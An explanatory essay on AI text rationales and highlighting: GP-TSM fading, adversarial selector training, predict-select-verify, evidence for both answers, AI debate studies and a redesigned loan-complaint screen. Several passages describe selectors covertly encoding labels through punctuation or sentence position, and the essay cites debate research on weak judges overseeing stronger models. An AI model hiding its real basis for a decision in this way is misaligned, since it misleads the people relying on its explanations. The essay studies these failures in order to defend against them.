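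In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues measured how well more than 450 people judged whether posts were toxic, using short written statements of the prejudice a post implied. On subtly toxic posts, explanations by human experts improved results by 7.2%, and machine-written ones by 2.4%. These results are better than the result for highlights in the Wikipedia experiment, but the posts, tasks and models were different. The gap between expert and machine-written explanations also suggests that the benefit of written explanations, like that of highlights, depends heavily on their quality.

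### Fading the rest of the text

Gu and colleagues' system, GP-TSM, fades the less important words instead of highlighting the important ones. It prints the most important words in black and everything else in lighter shades of grey. The words at each level of darkness still form grammatical sentences, so a reader can skip the grey without piecing fragments together.

The system produces the shades by shortening each paragraph again and again:

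1. It asks GPT-4 eight times to delete less important words without adding or changing any.
2. It restores the original wording wherever GPT-4 has changed it.
3. It scores the eight versions for how close they are to the original in meaning, how grammatical they are, how little GPT-4 rephrased, and how near they are to 85% of the previous length. It keeps the version with the best average.
4. It repeats the process on that version until GPT-4 finds nothing more to delete.

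The words deleted first appear in the lightest grey. For the kettle review, the first round might delete "in the first week" and a later round might delete "and the shop refused to take it back", leaving "The handle came off" in black.

In the main study, 18 people read three passages of about 450 words each from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and answered four questions on each. They read one passage with GP-TSM, one as plain text, and one with common words faded regardless of their role in the sentence. They scored significantly higher with GP-TSM than with plain text and finished in roughly eight minutes instead of nine. With common words faded, they scored significantly lower than with plain text and saved no time.

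About as many words were grey in both faded versions, so the difference in results came from which words were grey. Grammar may be part of the reason. Gu and colleagues showed participants GP-TSM next to a version without the grammar requirement. Fifteen of the 18 noticed a difference, and all 15 preferred the grammatical version. But they did not take a comprehension test with the ungrammatical one.

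An earlier study with another 18 people used the same design, with a person correcting GPT-4's deletions. One version had a slider that hid the grey words completely. With the slider, participants correctly answered on average about 0.75 more questions out of four than with plain text, a larger gain than with fading alone. Gu and colleagues still dropped the slider, partly because readers can't notice a bad deletion once the words are hidden. The test had no passages where the system had hidden something essential, so it could show the benefit of hiding words but not the main risk.

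These results are better than those for most highlights, but they come from small groups of fluent readers who knew they would be asked questions. GP-TSM also has a different purpose from a rationale. It marks what matters to the meaning of the text and does not show which words a classifier used.

Small words are a problem for this method too. Suppose an insurance contract contains the sentence "The insurer will pay at least £10,000." If the system fades "at least", the black text reads "The insurer will pay £10,000", which is still grammatical but turns a minimum into a fixed sum.

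For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals about GP-TSM and two other tools. The main worry, shared by nine of them, was that fading could make them miss something important. One mentioned "at least" and "at minimum", and another mentioned the difference between "must" and "may". A third participant called the tool "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word.

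Others liked it for the same reason it worried their colleagues, and one said it would spare them the first reading. Fifteen of the 22 already skimmed long documents often or very often. Without faded text, they might just skim the document themselves, and they could also miss an "at least" that way.

Ten participants preferred GP-TSM to AI-written summaries, and four preferred the summaries. Those who chose GP-TSM valued being able to check the grey text on the spot. One complained of summaries, "I don't know what got left out". But one participant found the grey words hard to ignore and kept trying to read everything, which they described as more difficult. Swoopes and colleagues demonstrated the tool on research papers, not legal documents, and did not test how well anyone understood a text. The interviews show what problems lawyers expect, but not how often those problems would occur.

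### When is highlighting worth using?

Carton, Ramírez, Nguyen and their colleagues all compared highlighted text with the same text unmarked, so their results aren't evidence against showing highlighted text instead of an extract. Even a careful reader can't tell from the words "breast cancer" alone whose illness it was, but can find out from the highlighted record. If a system shows a rationale, it should also show the full text unless privacy prevents it.

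It is harder to decide whether to highlight words in a text that people already have. Good highlights save time in simple sorting tasks, where the answer usually depends on one passage and a mistake does little harm. They are riskier when the important evidence could be anywhere in the text, as in a contract or a message from someone who may be suicidal. A worker who sees "**feeling calm today**" highlighted in such a message could stop reading before an unhighlighted sentence about giving away a dog, which can be a warning sign of suicide.

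Highlighting is most likely to help when the highlights are good and the reader has the time and a reason to check them. The students who judged HoT's answers had time left over, but many still accepted wrong answers. A bank employee handling a complaint has a stronger reason to look further, because the applicant has already said something is wrong. With the full letter open and "missed two payments" highlighted, he can read the rest of the sentence, which mentions the hospital stay.

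The order of reading may matter too. One of the lawyers would not use GP-TSM for a first reading, but would use it afterwards to refresh their memory. By then they would already have seen the "at least", but the faded version would save time only on later readings.

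## What else can reduce the risk?

Some systems can't show the full text, because it contains private details or the screen is too small. Designers can instead change the model, the extract, or the information that comes with it.

### Training the selector against what it leaves out

To discourage selectors from omitting evidence, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds an adversary, a third network that receives only the omitted words and learns to predict the label from them. Training then rewards the selector when the predictor succeeds and the adversary fails. The extra cost is

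omission cost = max(0, predictor's loss − adversary's loss + h)

The designer sets the margin h, and the penalty disappears once the adversary's loss is at least h higher than the predictor's. If the selector passes on "handle came off" from the kettle review but leaves out "the shop refused to take it back", the adversary can still predict that the review is negative, so the penalty pushes the selector to include both.

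One beer review in the paper calls the beer cloudy and "pretty gross", with "no head, no lacing". A model using Lei and colleagues' design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". The paper's full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which is much more informative.

The full model also gives its selector a label that a separate classifier has predicted from the whole text. This makes predictions more accurate but makes it easier for the selector to pass on a code for the label. The table shows results for reviews containing only the sentences about a beer's appearance, with rationales of about eight words.

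| Model | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from omitted words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with an adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector receives a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with an adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The adversary made a large difference to the selector that received a label but hardly any to the ordinary one. Even in the best case, the right label could be predicted from the omitted words 73% of the time, compared with 51.3% when there was nothing left to read. The selectors still left out a lot of evidence, perhaps because eight words can't hold it all.

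People also tried to guess the label from the omitted words. They were right 63.5% of the time with Lei and colleagues' design and 58.0% of the time with the full model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The adversary does not lead the selector to include evidence against the label. If the selector leaves "The kettle is beautiful" out of its rationale for a negative review, those words may cause the adversary to predict the wrong label, which lowers the selector's training loss.

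Encoding also remains a problem. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), it gets worse when designers build the selector and predictor from pretrained language models such as BERT. Liu and colleagues note that some of the proposed fixes can't rule it out.

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), the selector picked whole sentences, but in most cases it still signalled the label, usually through the sentence's position. To address this, the researchers divided each text into ten equal parts, compared where the selected sentences fell for each class, and rejected any version of the model in which the classes differed by more than 20% in any part. Other designers could copy this simple check.

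### Deciding first and finding support afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg call their alternative predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text and makes its decision.
2. The selector looks for words in the text that support this decision.
3. The system runs the same predictor on those words alone and accepts them only if the decision stays the same.

The selector can't make the decision unnoticed, because the predictor has already made it. This order doesn't reduce accuracy either. By contrast, FRESH, which selects words before predicting, made between 0% and 90% more errors than full-text models on the eight datasets for which Jacovi and Goldberg give figures, though the networks were not always comparable.

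The verification step tests whether the selected words are enough to produce the classifier's label, so it guarantees supporting evidence but not a complete account. Suppose the shop's name made the classifier label the kettle review negative. If the selector proposes "handle came off" and the classifier labels those three words negative too, they pass. The procedure doesn't check how the classifier would label the review without them. Running the classifier on the rest of the review would show that something else was also enough for the negative label, but not that it was the shop's name.

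Many selections can pass the test, and some are useless, such as the single word "nice" for a positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore let the user ask why the model predicted one class and not another. The user marks words that seem to support the other class. If the model predicts that class from those words, the system searches for the fewest extra words that restore the original prediction.

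In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a model misclassified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model correctly answered "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the mistake. A developer learns more from this than from a list of technical words in the article, but Jacovi and Goldberg offer it as an illustration and did not test whether it helps people.

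Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, also classify first and extract afterwards. They define evidence as information that lets a user quickly check whether a prediction is correct. Their example is "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." A classifier may rely on "horror", because horror films tend to get poor ratings, but an expert would mark "lacks cohesion" as the evidence for a negative review.

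One extractor was trained on about 1,200 movie reviews in which people had marked the evidence. The system classified 93.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.1% for the classifier alone, so adding the extractor did not reduce accuracy. The extracts scored only 46.3 out of 100 for agreement with the words people had marked. An extractor trained this way might show "lacks cohesion" even when the classifier had relied on "horror". That extract would help someone check the label, but it would hide the classifier's bias against horror films.

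### How short can a rationale be?

No single length suits every task. A date may settle one question, while the answer to another is spread over half a review. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the designer set a target share of sentences, π, for each task. The cost for one text is

cost = prediction loss + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

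Here pⱼ is the selector's probability of choosing sentence j, KL measures how far that probability is from the target, and β sets how much the distance counts. A designer can base π on the share of sentences that human annotators marked, or try several values and compare the results.

An ordinary length penalty can remove more text than intended. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the target was to keep 20% of the sentences. A model with such a penalty kept only 4% on average, while the model of Paranjape and colleagues kept 22%.

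The table compares predictions made from the full text, from the model's own rationales, and from the sentences people marked. The scores are not plain accuracy but weighted F1, which counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

| Task | Target share of sentences (%) | Full text | Model's rationale | Sentences people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 40 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 20 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
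| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 25 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 20 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Results of medical trials | 20 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

Short rationales lower the score by seven points on movie reviews and barely lower it on BoolQ. People mark sentences to justify an answer they already know. In a positive review they would mark the praise and skip the complaints, so the selection gives away part of the answer. The higher scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence that a good selection works better than the full text.

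Marking sentences by hand can still help in training. When Paranjape and colleagues gave the selector marked sentences for a quarter of the training texts, the score rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, close to the full-text scores, but it reached only 85.4 on movie reviews.

The target is an average for the task, but after training the system takes the same share from every text. It cuts six sentences from a ten-sentence movie review whether or not they matter. Designers who choose π by the prediction score also measure how much text the model needs, which may be less than a person needs, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

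### Whole sentences and rewritten snippets

Selecting whole sentences keeps a "not" with the word it negates, and usually keeps the subject too. It also prevents the selector from using single punctuation marks as a code, although the selector can still use the positions of the sentences that way.

But a whole sentence can mislead when the next one changes its meaning. A model from Paranjape and colleagues called a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* positive, partly because of sentences that praised the first *Babe* film. Each sentence was complete and accurately copied, as were the sentences in the misleading news summaries that Zhang and colleagues found.

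A system could rewrite each extract so that it makes sense alone. "It is useless", taken from the remark about the brother, would become "The reviewer's brother says the kettle is useless." This restores the speaker and the subject. It still leaves out "but I use it every day", because rewriting a sentence doesn't add opposing evidence.

Rewriting an extract also makes it harder to check, because software can search the source for an exact quotation but not for a sentence that a language model has reworded. If the model misidentifies who or what "he" or "it" refers to, the rewrite can turn a vague extract into a clear false statement. A safer design leaves the quotation unchanged and puts the missing context in a separate note, so that readers can tell the source's words from the software's.

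### Showing evidence for the other answer

Readers are less likely to accept a one-sided extract if they can see the best words for the other side. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, trained a system to find a separate rationale for each class. To learn what counts as evidence for "positive", it uses two selectors and a judge network:

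- One selector picks words from reviews that really are positive.
- The other picks words from negative reviews and tries to make them look like the first selector's choices.
- The judge network tries to tell which selector the words came from.

Full stops don't help the first selector, because the second can pick them from negative reviews too. The first selector does better with words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. Chang and colleagues proved that picking such words is the best strategy for both selectors in a simplified setting where words occur independently of each other.

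For a beer with a good rating for its appearance, the system chose "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence. The second phrase comes from a passage about how the beer feels in the mouth, so it isn't evidence about appearance. A system that must give evidence for both sides will choose a phrase for each, even if one is irrelevant, and this may make a clear case look balanced.

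Chang and colleagues tested each side separately. When people saw only the words in a beer review that supported the wrong rating, they guessed the rating wrong 59% to 69% of the time, depending on which aspect of the beer was rated. When they saw only the words that supported the right rating, 81% to 85% of their guesses were correct. No one saw both sets of words together, so the experiment confirms that one-sided explanations can mislead people but doesn't test whether showing both sides helps.

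Perez and colleagues combined sentences for every answer, and people then answered most questions correctly. Later researchers have tested a more active version in which two AI models debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. Two models that could read the story each defended one answer for three rounds. The judges saw the models' arguments and quotations from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

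For comparison, other judgements followed a conversation with one model, which defended the wrong answer half the time. Each version had a total limit of 900 words, so a longer text can't explain the difference.

| What the judge had | People correct (%) | AI judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60 | 48 |
| One model defending one answer | 78 | 54 |
| Two models defending opposite answers | 88 | 76 |

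More persuasive models made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when the judges saw arguments from only one model. Making a single rationale more convincing may therefore make judgments based on it less accurate.

AI judges did worse when the models could argue but not quote, and better when the models could only quote. Khan and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with people. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the model defending the right answer made a weak case, usually because it had picked poor quotations. The result of a debate therefore still depends on which parts of the hidden text the models quote.

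Later studies mostly found that judges do better when they hear two opposing sides than when they hear one, but the gain over having no help varies. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges, debate beat a single adviser on every task. Debate also beat having no help when the judge could not see the text, but it made little or no difference on other tasks. It never did as well as giving the judge the text.

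In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Someone reading an extract is missing most of the text, so opposing extracts should help them.

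### Opening a quotation in its source

A link can take the reader from an extract to its place in the source. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI-written answers about scientific research. When the reader clicks a sentence in an answer, the system splits it into separate claims and shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict each one. Clicking an excerpt opens the paper at the highlighted passage, with a short AI-written note on how it relates to the claim. If the passage cites another study, the reader can open excerpts from that study too.

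Fifteen students experienced in reading research papers used this design for one claim and a chatbot loaded with the same papers for another. They had ten minutes for each, then rewrote the claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 when students had used the links and 2.87 when they had used the chatbot.

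When using the links, students opened excerpts in their sources a median of 20 times, while with the chatbot they opened a median of two papers. Six of the eight rewritten claims that mentioned evidence on both sides came from students using the links. One student said that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me" to ask for the contradictory perspective.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the whole design at once, so the result doesn't show how much the links contributed or whether the notes helped. The software correctly labelled only 73.5% of the excerpts that an expert considered supportive. It drew only on papers that the answer already cited, so it could not correct a biased choice of papers. The system was too slow for everyday use, and the researchers looked up some sources by hand.

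The students also had ten minutes for a single claim and were told to review the evidence, whereas a moderator with a long queue may never click a link to the full text. But a link has an advantage over printing the text when privacy is a concern, because the system can check who is asking before it opens a patient's record.

### What should users know about an extract?

A notice can state how much the software left out, whether the extract is a summary or supporting evidence, and how often such extracts mislead people.

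Chang and colleagues gave their participants more information than most real screens do. A black square replaced each hidden word, so people could see how much was missing and where. The instructions warned that the hidden words might include a negation, and gave the example of "This is not bad" shown as "This is ■ bad". People who saw only the words for the wrong side still chose that side more than half the time. Every participant got the warning, so the study can't show whether it helped, but it did not solve the problem.

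People also find it hard to tell when they have seen enough of a text. In the test where people saw only the words a selector had omitted, they had the option to say that the text was not sufficient to judge the review. When they judged it anyway, they were right only 66% to 69% of the time. A general warning that something is missing still leaves readers to decide whether they have seen enough.

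Jacovi and Goldberg argue for distinguishing a summary from supporting evidence, but they did not test the distinction on users. Labeling an ordinary select-then-predict model's rationale a "summary" would be wrong, because the selector may already have computed an answer. For predict-select-verify, an accurate label would be "These words support the answer. Other words may have influenced it."

Shen and colleagues called for telling users that rationales can mislead, but their experiment did not test such a notice. To tell users how often this happens, a company would have to measure it on the system it uses, because a rate from news summaries is weak evidence about loan letters. The company could show staff a sample of extracts, ask what they think each full text says, and then show them the full texts and count how often they were wrong. Readers couldn't use the rate to work out which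 extracts to doubt, but a high rate would be a good reason to stop using extracts alone.

### One screen, redesigned

Take the bank that refused a loan because of a letter. Suppose the letter has 12 sentences. The bank employee who handles the applicant's complaint now sees this:

> Suggestion: refuse
>
> Reason: missed two payments

A better screen might look like this:

> Suggestion: refuse
>
> Supports refusing: "I **missed two payments** in March while I was in hospital, and I have paid on time ever since."
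>
> Supports lending: "I have **worked at the same bakery for six years**."
>
> These are 2 of the letter's 12 sentences. The software chose them after making its suggestion, and other parts of the letter may have influenced it.
>
> Test: with an address in another district, the suggestion changes to "lend".
>
> Open the full letter

Clicking either quotation opens the letter at that sentence. The employee can now see the hospital stay and the applicant's steady job without searching for them. He also learns that the address mattered, which he could not have learned from any quotations about missed payments. The software replaces the address instead of deleting it, so the classifier still receives a normal letter.

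The test covers only what the bank thought to test. If the classifier also reacts to the applicant's spelling, for example, the new screen won't show it.

Before using the screen, the bank should try both versions on letters where the model's suggestion is known to be wrong. It should count how many wrong suggestions employees accept with each version, separately from their overall accuracy, and measure how long each letter takes.
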